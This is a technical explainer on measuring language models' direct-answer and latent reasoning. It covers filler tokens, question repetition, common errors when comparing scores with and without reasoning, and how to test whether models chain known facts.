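Very long filler sharply lowered accuracy. With 8,192 spaces, the three largest models scored between 17% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. Jang and colleagues suggest that models rarely see such long runs of repeated tokens in training.

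On mathematics problems, scores fell sharply when the filler came after the word "Answer:" instead of before it. A model that has just read "Answer:" and a long row of spaces is likely to continue with another space.

### Larger gains in recent large models

*Reading Between the Dots* covers four tasks in which a model must find at least one intermediate value. One task lists made-up variables, such as bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, and asks for 2 × cad − 29. The model must find that cad is 79 before it can reach the answer, 129, and it must ignore irrelevant variables. Each prompt contains five solved examples with the same filler, and the model must give only its answer.

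| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Give one letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Give one letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
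| Solve a system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Kimi K2 got an easier version of the equations, so its scores on that task aren't directly comparable with DeepSeek's. For the first row, the researchers had removed every fact that the model did not reliably know. DeepSeek V3 still failed 46% of those questions without filler, so most of its errors probably came from misusing the facts rather than not knowing them.

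A small net gain can hide larger changes in individual answers. On the sums of two facts, the counting filler turned 135 of DeepSeek's 1,500 answers from wrong to right. The reported significance test implies that about 80 others went from right to wrong.

Filler placed before the question brought no gain on these tasks, so a longer prompt is not enough by itself. Each position in a transformer can use only the tokens before it, so the model could not use that filler to work on a question that came later. Scores on the one-fact task were about ten points lower when the filler's numbers or letters were scrambled than when they were in order, so a disruptive sequence seems to take away some of the benefit. As the filler got longer, the gains levelled off and then shrank.

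Other models and tasks give less consistent results. A Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters improved only from 43% to 47% on the letter task and did not improve on addition. Baherwani and colleagues tested another large Qwen3 model on four-digit multiplication with 17 types of filler. The types that hurt most when the prompt had no examples helped most when it had five or ten, and vice versa. Every type helped when the task was to count the variables a piece of code assigns.

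Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler can invalidate a test. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours, because the model wrote long replies instead of using the short answer format. Grading answers only as right or wrong would have made this look like a loss of arithmetic ability.

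### Reading and swapping hidden states

*Reading Between the Dots* looks beyond scores to what the network computes at the filler positions. Normally the network calculates next-token probabilities only from its top layer. Researchers use the *logit lens* to apply the same calculation to the output of lower layers. If "74" is the most likely number at one of the dots after the tungsten question, the network has probably retrieved tungsten's atomic number there.

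For sums that DeepSeek V3 got right after ten dots, the first fact appeared near the start of the dots and the second appeared later. The total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. At the best combination of layer and position, the top number matched the first fact in 79% of these examples and the second in 58%.

When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still readable, but the sum was nearly absent. The missing sum is partly expected, since a model about to output a different number is unlikely to represent the correct one. The presence of both facts is better evidence that the model recalled them but failed to add them.

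When filler was added to the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as without it, but were spread over many positions. This helps explain why filler could be useful for a calculation whose steps depend on each other. The calculation is short enough to fit within one pass, and the extra positions may give the network more chances to pick the right variable or repeat a step.

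A value might be readable from a network's hidden states but have no effect on the answer. Hidden states are numbers the network stores for each token and can use at later positions. To test whether those at the filler positions matter, the researchers swapped them between questions. For example, "the atomic number of silicon plus 62" is 76, and "the atomic number of tungsten plus 62" is 136. The researchers replaced the hidden states at the filler positions of the silicon question with those from the tungsten question, and left the question itself unchanged. If the filler positions affect the answer, 136 should become more likely.

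Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, a swap changed the answer 35% of the time but produced the other question's answer in only 6% of cases, so most of the swaps that changed the answer only disrupted the calculation.

A more precise version of the test, on sums of two facts, gives stronger evidence. The researchers swapped only the 12 filler positions, out of 53, where the first fact was readable. This had 93% of the effect of swapping all 53, while swapping the other 41 did very little. So the filler positions held information that DeepSeek V3 used. But the researchers chose these tasks because the intermediate values are easy to name, and the result doesn't show that every gain from filler arises this way.

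### Repeating the question

Repeating the question also adds tokens, but they contain relevant text and no worked steps, so this method falls between filler and a chain of thought. A model normally processes the first words of a question without access to the later ones. With a second copy, it can use the whole first copy when processing every word of the second.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the whole prompt twice and asked them not to reason. Repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened it in none. Their significance threshold was loose, but chance would have produced only a few improvements and about as many declines. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as the explanation about reading order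 predicts. On a task that asks for the 25th name in a list, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so in these models the gain came from the repeated content. The padding prompt also included an instruction to ignore the periods, so this test differs slightly from the other filler experiments. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt produced 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They point out that models often restate the question when they reason.

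Repeating only part of the prompt may not help. Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question on three question-answering datasets and found no effect. If the answer depends on a passage, the model still processes that passage only once when the question is repeated.

Greenblatt compared filler and repetition on 17 models. The table shows five of them on 600 arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each.

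| Model | Plain question | Filler counting to 100 | Question given ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

Filler tokens helped Opus 4.5 about as much as repeating the question did. GPT-5.2 improved clearly only with the repeated question. DeepSeek V3 did not improve significantly with either on this task, but filler nearly doubled its score on the equations, so a result on one task is weak evidence about another.

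Gemini 3 Pro's 21-point drop may have occurred because Greenblatt chose the amount of filler from tests on Anthropic's models, and that amount didn't suit Gemini. Counting filler doesn't always harm this model, though. *Reading Between the Dots* cites later work by Greenblatt in which counting to 300 raised its accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. Checking the length and format of Gemini's arithmetic replies would be a sensible first step toward explaining the drop.

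### What to add to a direct-answer test

If filler raises a model's score, the plain direct-answer score understates what the model can do without written steps. An evaluator can find this out with a few extra conditions:

| Condition | Prompt for the tungsten sum | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filler after the question | Question, 20 dots, "Answer:" | Whether extra positions help |
| Filler before the question | 20 dots, question, "Answer:" | Whether a longer prompt is enough by itself |
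| Repeated question | Question twice, "Answer:" | Whether a second reading helps |
| Written steps | Question, about 20 tokens of working, "Answer:" | What the content of the steps adds |

Any examples in the prompt should have the same form as the test item, including the filler. If the prompt contains a sentence announcing the filler, a further control can keep that sentence and omit the filler, to check that the wording isn't causing the gain.

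The evaluator should insert the filler instead of asking the model to write it. When Kimi K2.5 had to produce its own filler in *Reading Between the Dots*, only 71% of its attempts followed the format, and the researchers calculated accuracy on those alone, which may have been on easier or harder questions than the rest. With inserted filler, the evaluator can score every item and report the share of unreadable replies. It also helps to report how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, because a small average gain may come from many changes in both directions.

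The evaluator must choose the type and length of filler using items outside the test. Suppose 17 types of filler have no real effect, but each changes 10% of the answers on a 200-item test at random, half for the better on average. The best of the 17 will still typically score about 4 percentage points above the direct answer. To avoid this, the evaluator can set aside some items, try two or three types on them at lengths such as 30, 100 and 300, and run only the best combination on the test. When comparing several models, the evaluator should repeat this search for each one, with the same options and the same number of practice items. Fixing a single length in advance also avoids this bias, but it may suit some models badly, as Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score suggests.

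## How comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning scores go wrong

Choosing a filler length using the test itself can produce a false gain. Comparisons between reasoning and direct answers can mislead in several other ways, even when no run hits its token limit and no reasoning leaks into the direct answers. Readers often can't detect these problems from the published scores.

### Models with different weights

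The score gap between a reasoning model and a separately trained "instruct" model, such as OLMo's Think and Instruct versions, includes the effects of all the other differences in their training.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) tested conversational behaviour and found that separately trained reasoning models scored 1.9 to 2.7 points lower than chat models on a quality called "warm restraint", which suggested that reasoning lowered scores. But when the researchers tested 11 models with reasoning on and off, none scored significantly worse with reasoning on, and three scored significantly better. The average change was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from comparing different models.

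The clearest sign of this error is an effect that disappears when the weights stay the same. The usual remedy is to test one model with thinking switched on and off, but a model's lowest setting doesn't always turn reasoning off completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that Google's gemini-3-flash-preview still reasons a little at its "minimal" setting. A comparison with that setting will probably understate the effect of reasoning.

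Training a model to work in both modes may also make its direct answers less accurate. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that Qwen3 models with thinking off were less accurate on questions with numerical answers than older Qwen2.5-Instruct models of similar or smaller size. Comparing Qwen3 with thinking on and off still shows how much thinking helps Qwen3, but it may overstate how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing a good model that never thinks.

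Differences in training can also distort comparisons of how much thinking helps models of different sizes. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) explains that the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters learned from larger models, while the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models went through a longer training process of their own. If thinking helps the 32-billion model more than the 14-billion one, the reason may be training rather than size. The researchers therefore added pairs of models that differ in size but share a training recipe.

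### More help for one condition

Researchers tend to put more work into the condition that interests them. They may choose its prompt carefully and run the other condition with default settings, or include examples in only one condition.

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examines seven popular papers that compare models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. In most of them, the score before training was well below what the model's developer or independent testers had measured. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, answer parsing, sampling settings and examples could have produced much of the improvement without reinforcement learning.

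*Spurious Rewards* reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, from about 49%. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the untrained model at 64.3%. If the trained model's score of about 70% is right, the gain was only about 6 points. But better settings might have raised the trained model's score too, so measuring the gain requires running both models the same way. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release the trained weights and every answer so that others can check.

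The number of attempts can also differ. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes papers that give the trained model many attempts per problem and the original model only one or five. The effect can be large, since a model that solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in four attempts 76% of the time.

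A baseline score far below the developer's published score is a good reason to suspect that the baseline got less help than the reasoning condition. The remedy is to tune both conditions equally on practice items and give them the same number of attempts on the test.

### A scorer that rejects one format

Models often format direct answers differently from answers given after reasoning. A model may give a bare letter in one condition and put the full text of the option in a LaTeX box in the other. If the scorer recognises only one of these formats, it will mark correct answers in the other format as wrong, and the resulting gap in scores can be mistaken for a difference in ability.

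*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) applied three scoring rules to the same 4,000 answers that Qwen3-8B gave to MATH-500 problems. It then trained the model to reason more briefly and applied the same rules to its new answers.

| Scoring rule | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Find a line starting with "Answer:" and compare the text | 18.6% | 85.0% |
| Accept a boxed answer too, and compare the text | 78.2% | 85.7% |
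| Check whether the answers are mathematically equal | 96.4% | 93.0% |

The training seems to have raised the score by 66 points, raised it by 8 or lowered it by 3, depending on the scoring rule. It mainly changed how the model wrote its answers. Before training, the model usually put them in a box, as its developers had taught it, even though the prompt asked for an "Answer:" line. The 3-point loss is mostly a scoring error, because the third rule missed some correct "Answer:" lines. Recognising them raised the score after training by 3.2 points, but the score before training by at most 0.7.

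The same problem affected a widely used public ranking, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The company's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) regraded all 3,751 models' answers to difficult mathematics problems, and scores rose by an average of 4.66 points. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because the old scorer could not read their boxed answers.

The rule for extracting an answer can change how models rank. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tried five rules on MMLU answers from reasoning models. With the strictest rule, Qwen3-8B ranked above Qwen3-32B. They then gave each model the question and its whole response again, followed by "Answer:", and scored the short answer it produced. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 82.1% under its best rule to 87.1% and put it first.

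People checked 300 cases where the two methods disagreed, and the new method matched their reading much more often. This is better evidence that the new method extracts answers correctly than a higher score, which doesn't prove it. But the new method can also produce an answer when the original reasoning never reached one. The evaluator should report those cases separately, since a user might have received no answer.

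The share of unreadable answers can also differ between conditions. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), Qwen3-32B gave malformed answers to 22% of questions about tumour codes without thinking and 18% with thinking. This four-point difference can easily look like a difference in medical knowledge.

The remedy is to apply the same scorer to both conditions and read a sample of the answers it rejects. A sample of the answers it accepts should also be checked, because a scorer can accept wrong answers. For example, if a problem asks the model to factor $x^2 - 2x + 1$, a scorer that accepts any equal expression would mark the model correct for repeating the original expression.

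### Noise from seeds, settings and software

A language model usually picks its next token partly at random, so its score changes from run to run. The *seed* is the number that starts the random choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests, then varied the settings and the computers.

| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Seed | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, worst on the smallest tests |
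| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | 22.2% against 17.7% for one model, no change for another |

The software result is weaker than it looks, because the 4.5-point difference is four answers out of 90 (three runs of 30 problems). Prompt format had a clearer effect. Models did best with a prompt written for mathematics and the chat template they were trained on, which marks where each message begins and ends. Most did worse without the template.

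AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of up to 4 points could still be noise.

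Ten runs give a good estimate of how a model does on those 30 problems, but its score on 30 similar problems could be quite different. Testing whether reasoning helps with competition mathematics in general therefore requires more problems as well as more runs.

### Comparing answers in pairs

Suppose a model answers 500 questions directly and gets 300 right. With reasoning, it gets 330 right. The evaluator should match the two answers to each question before testing whether the difference is real:

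| | Reasoning right | Reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 260 | 40 |
| Direct answer wrong | 70 | 130 |

The model answered 70 items correctly only with reasoning and 40 only without it. The other 390 items had the same result both times, so they don't favour either condition. If reasoning made no difference overall, each of the 110 items that changed would be equally likely to be correct only with reasoning or only without it. We would then expect about 55 to be correct only with reasoning, with a standard deviation of about 5.2. The actual count of 70 is almost three standard deviations above that.

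*McNemar's test* uses this comparison. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(70-40)^2}{70+40} = \frac{900}{110} \approx 8.2.$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.004, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in 1,000.

An unpaired test treats the scores as if they came from two separate sets of 500 questions, and gives a p-value of about 0.05. Some questions are much easier than others, and the unpaired test counts that variation as noise even though both conditions used the same questions. If the answers in the two conditions were unrelated, we would expect about 132 gains and 102 losses, and McNemar's test would also give about 0.05.

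Pairing also gives a more precise estimate of the gain. The estimated gain is 6 points either way, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 10 points with pairing and about 0 to 12 without.

The test has several versions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference between gains and losses before squaring it, which here gives a test statistic of 7.6 and a p-value of about 0.006. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) calculates the exact probability from a binomial distribution, which is safer when few items change. The software library *evalci* (2026) switches to the exact version when fewer than 25 items change, and it also adds a confidence interval.

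When each item has several runs, the evaluator can average them and use a *permutation test*, which randomly swaps the two conditions within each item many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Treating ten runs of 500 questions as 5,000 separate questions would make the result look far more certain than it is.

All these tests need the result for every item. If a paper publishes only total scores, readers have to use an unpaired test and may miss a real difference.

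### Reading the losses

The 40 losses deserve as much attention as the 30-item net gain. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 6,828 school science questions with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on corrected about 745 of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers but made 72 of its correct answers wrong. For Hunyuan-7B, the counts were about 1,396 and 512. Hunyuan-7B had the larger net gain, 13 percentage points against 10, but it also had seven times as many correct answers turn wrong.

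When a model gets an item wrong only after more reasoning, reading its response can show whether it reasoned badly or the test went wrong. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answered an AIME problem correctly with a smaller token budget and incorrectly with a larger one. In 54 cases, the model found the right answer and then abandoned it. For example, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then changed its answer to 198 to correct for supposed double-counting. In another 16, it drifted into a different approach, and the remaining 10 came from degraded output.

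The researchers looked only at answers that went from right to wrong, so these 80 cases don't show that reconsidering does more harm than good. Reconsidering may have corrected many other answers. An evaluator should also read a sample of answers that went from wrong to right.

Some of the losses will also be chance. To estimate how many, the evaluator can run the direct condition twice and count the correct answers that turn wrong on the second run. If that happens 35 times, chance could explain most of the 40 losses with reasoning. If it happens only five times, reasoning is probably causing errors. If most of those errors are on one kind of question, it may be best to turn reasoning off for that kind. In the example, choosing the better condition for each question would give 370 correct answers, but no real system could choose perfectly.

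### Memorised answers and ceilings

A model that has memorised the answer to a test question can answer it without reasoning. Memorised questions therefore raise the non-reasoning score and can hide a benefit that reasoning would bring on new questions. If reasoning helps the model recall memorised answers, these questions can also produce a gain that doesn't come from solving the problem.

To check for memorised items, Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each mathematics problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer on 58.0% of MATH-500 problems and 52.5% of problems from AMC 2023, an American competition, but on none from AIME 2025, which was newer than the model. A small Llama model scored 2.8% on MATH-500 and 0% on the other two. Tu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's training data contained the older problems.

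This is probably right, although difficulty could explain part of the pattern. AIME problems are harder than most of MATH-500, and a strong model can sometimes guess the end of an easy problem and solve it. Reproducing the hidden text word for word would be better evidence of memorisation than reaching the right answer.

Memorisation can change how much reasoning seems to help, even when the same model is tested on the same items with and without reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* argues that its comparison of thinking conditions doesn't depend on whether the model saw an item in training, but comparing a model with itself only prevents one model from having an advantage over another. The paper's main results are better protected because they use newly written items, with older sets only as a further check.

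Easy items can also hide the benefit of reasoning. If a model answers 485 of 500 items correctly without reasoning, reasoning can add at most 15 correct answers. This could explain why reasoning had so little effect on Gemma4-31B in the easier tasks that Larni and colleagues used. If scores are near the maximum both with and without reasoning, the evaluator needs to test harder items before concluding that reasoning has no effect.

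### A scaffold counted as the model

On tasks with many steps, a model runs inside a *scaffold* or *harness*, software that sends it observations, carries out its actions and controls which parts of its earlier work it can see. The same model weights can get very different scores in different harnesses.

The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, its developers tested GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

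| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness changed the measured effect of reasoning as well as the overall score. Moving from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points on the Standard harness but only 1.9 on the Provider Adapter, where there was little room for improvement. Low effort seemed to lower the score severely on one harness and not at all on the other. An evaluator who used only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how reasoning affects Astra on the other.

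Astra's score rose by 61.5 points even with effort set to none, where it should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. Preserved reasoning may therefore not be the main cause of the higher scores. Better handling of the long game history more likely explains that gain, unless the model was still reasoning at that setting.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but its objection is reasonable. If a model has to work out the game again at every move, it benefits much less from reasoning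 than it would in a product that preserves its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize answers that the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, still a very large improvement. TNW admits that its own launch article made the same mistake.

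A harness effect usually shows up as a jump in score without a change of model. Comparing one harness with reasoning to another without it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the harness, so an evaluator studying reasoning on long tasks should test each harness with reasoning on and off.

### Training gains that shrink

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones, is a common way to train native reasoning. Tu and colleagues argue that the method works but that papers often overstate the gains. Tu's group and Hochlehnert's group separately retested three models on AIME 2024. All three started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 28.7% when Hochlehnert's group tested it.

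| Trained model | Developers' score | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | 29.7% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | 37.0% |

Open-RS3's gain almost disappears in both retests. DeepScaleR keeps about 8 points of its gain, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it also improved on other tests.

STILL-3's lower score is more likely due to differences in prompts, sampling settings or scoring than to its developers having averaged 64 attempts, which Tu and colleagues give as part of the explanation. Averaging single attempts doesn't raise the expected score, and Tu and colleagues averaged 32 themselves. Their full comparison is also more mixed than their argument suggests, because eight of the 14 published scores fell when they retested the model, but six rose. A lower score after training doesn't by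 itself mean a smaller gain, because the starting model might also score lower under the new settings.

Some gains are clearly real. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a method called Oat-Zero raised its MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%, though the Qwen developers' own instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9%. On AIME, the Oat-Zero training added 7 points on the 2024 problems and almost nothing on the 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this difference as a sign of overfitting to older tests.

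Researchers also disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Sceptics point out that the original model often catches up when both models get many attempts. DeepScaleR partly fits this pattern. Its lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 fell from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, but it kept a 2.2-point lead on AIME 2025.

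*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can give a model new abilities. It cites experiments on artificial tasks in which training greatly improved success over many attempts, and suggests that getting better at individual steps lets a model complete long solutions it couldn't reach before. Tu and colleagues also describe studies in which longer training led to solutions that sampling the original model didn't find.

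In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that surprising findings, such as large gains from a single training example, depend on how well the model could already do the task. This could reconcile some of the results. If they are right, results from Qwen on familiar mathematics problems may be weak evidence about other models or tasks.

Higher accuracy on one attempt is enough to show that training made a model more reliable, but not that it created a new ability. To show a new ability, researchers need to give both the original and the trained model many attempts, with equally good settings, on problems that neither has seen.

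### What to report

A report that compares scores with and without reasoning must state:

- the exact model version and effort setting in each condition, and whether the weights are the same
- the prompts, examples, sampling settings and number of attempts, and how the evaluator chose them
- the harness, including its tools and what it keeps between steps
- the token limit, average tokens used and share of unfinished runs in each condition
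- the scorer and its version, with the share of unreadable answers in each condition
- the number of items and runs, and how much the score varied between runs
- how many items reasoning gained and lost, with a confidence interval from a paired test
- where the items came from, when they became public and any check for memorisation
- what the evaluator found when reading the losses, with the individual answers if possible

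## How to test whether a model can chain facts it knows

Nikola Tesla died at 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. A model that knows both facts has the information it needs to answer "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?", an example adapted from Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026). The question has two *hops*, or facts that the model must look up and pass on to reach the answer. The value that links them, 86, is the *bridge*. The model must find the bridge before it can look up the second fact, unlike in the tungsten sum.

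Most of the work in testing whether a model can chain two facts goes into checking that it knows both and that it has no easier way to get the answer. A wrong answer doesn't show a failure to chain the facts if the model was missing one of them, and a model with an easier route can answer correctly without chaining them.

### From single facts to the chained question

The evaluator first writes each hop as a separate question: "At what age did Nikola Tesla die?" and "What element has atomic number 86?" The second question must contain the correct bridge, 86, even if the model answered the first question incorrectly, because otherwise one missing fact could be counted as two.

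The next step is to keep only the chains for which the model knows every fact. If the model must answer the chained question directly, it should answer the one-hop questions directly too, because reasoning may help it recall facts that it can't recall at once. One right answer is also weak evidence that the model knows a fact. If a model answers each one-hop question correctly 95% of the time, it will get both questions in a two-hop chain right only about 90% of the time when the evaluator asks them again. About a tenth of the chains would then seem to fail even if the model combined facts perfectly. Asking each question several times, in different wordings, reduces this error. The evaluator can measure how much of it remains by running the one-hop questions a second time.

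The model then answers the chained question in the same format, and any examples in the prompt use other facts. Next, it answers the same question with a chain of thought. Since the model has already recalled every fact without reasoning, most of any improvement should come from writing down the intermediate answer rather than from better recall. If it still fails, the question may be ambiguous or the answer key may be wrong.

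Greenblatt checked a set of chained questions by giving them to Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, and it got 96.8% right. It also got 99.7% of the single hops right. These checks show that the questions are sound and that Opus 4.5 knows the facts, but they give little evidence about what older models know. GPT-4 got only 9.7% of the two-hop questions right when answering directly, and it may have missed some because it didn't know the facts.

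Filtering for known facts also gives each model a different test. A model that knows more facts is tested on more chains with obscure facts, which may be harder to combine. To compare two models, the evaluator should use the chains whose facts both models know and report how many chains the filter removed for each model.

### Four measures of the compositionality gap

Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions and the two one-hop questions behind each. It gets the first part right on 90 items, the second on 88, and both on 80. It gets the two-hop question right on 60 items, including 56 of the 80 where it got both parts right. On the other 24, it answers both parts correctly but gets the two-hop question wrong.

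Let $n$ be the number of items, $K$ the set of items where the model gets both parts right, and $W$ the set where it gets the whole right. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of items where it gets the first and second part right, respectively.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known chains that fail | $\lvert K \setminus W\rvert / \lvert K\rvert$ | 24/80 = 30% |
| Share of all items with known parts and a failed whole | $\lvert K \setminus W\rvert / n$ | 24/100 = 24% |
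| Difference in rates | $(\lvert K\rvert - \lvert W\rvert)/n$ | 80% − 60% = 20 points |
| Shortfall from the product of part scores | $p_1 p_2 - \lvert W\rvert/n$ | 79.2% − 60% ≈ 19 points |

The share of known chains that a model fails is the most direct measure of whether it can combine facts it knows. Dividing the failures by all items instead mixes this ability with how much the model knows, and can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a weaker model knows both parts of only 40 of the 100 items and fails on 16 of those. It fails on 40% of its known chains, against 30% for the first model, but these failures make up only 16% of all items, against 24%.

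The difference in rates is lower because the four items that the model got right without knowing both parts cancel out four real failures.

When a paper publishes only total scores, multiplying a model's scores on the two parts gives a useful estimate of how many chained questions it should get right, but this assumes that knowing one part is unrelated to knowing the other. If a model knows both parts of the same 50 questions out of 100, and neither part of the rest, the product predicts 25 right answers. If it got 40 right, it would seem to do better than its knowledge allows, even though it failed at least 10 questions for which it knew both parts.

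All four numbers are uncertain because there are so few items. The 30% figure is based on only 80 chains, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 40%.

### Press and colleagues, and the self-ask prompt

Press and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "compositionality gap" in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They measured it as the share of questions a model gets wrong despite knowing each fact needed for the answer. They asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the models often failed to combine facts they could recall separately.

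They also proposed a prompt called *self-ask*, which has the model write follow-up questions and answer them before giving its final answer. For the Tesla question, the model would write "How old was Tesla when he died?", answer 86, and then write "Which element has atomic number 86?" Because the intermediate answer is written out, an evaluator can see which hop went wrong. Success with self-ask shows that the model can divide the question and chain the facts in writing, but it doesn't show that the model can do so when answering directly.

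Newer models also have a gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested several model families on four tasks with 100 examples each. One task gives a book and asks for its author's year of birth. The smallest Llama 3 model failed 72% of the chains whose every hop it got right, and the largest failed 39%, with no improvement between the versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The paper's wording could also mean percentages of all examples, but its graph of these results divides by the number of chains whose every hop the model got right.

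The gap was smaller in reasoning models. It was 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. However, the models in each pair have different weights, and the reasoning models had only 2,000 tokens for reasoning.

Some of the remaining failures may come from the scoring. One of the four tasks gives an English word, asks for its antonym in Spanish, and accepts only one answer. For "bogus", that answer is "auténtico", the translation of "authentic". A model might say "authentic" when asked for the antonym alone but choose "genuine" in the chained question and answer "genuino", which would be scored as a failure to combine. Chained questions work best when each hop has only one right answer.

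Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on 18 tasks. Across tasks, the share of items on which the model knew every hop did not predict the share on which it solved the full problem ($r^2 = 0.00$).

### Right answers without the bridge

A *shortcut* lets a model answer a chained question correctly without doing the intermediate step. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" has two hops, from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. But many texts about the song also mention Ono, so a model could associate her with *Imagine* without identifying Lennon. The training text may also contain the whole chained question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* cites evidence that memorised answers can explain much, though not all, of models' success on such questions without a chain of thought.

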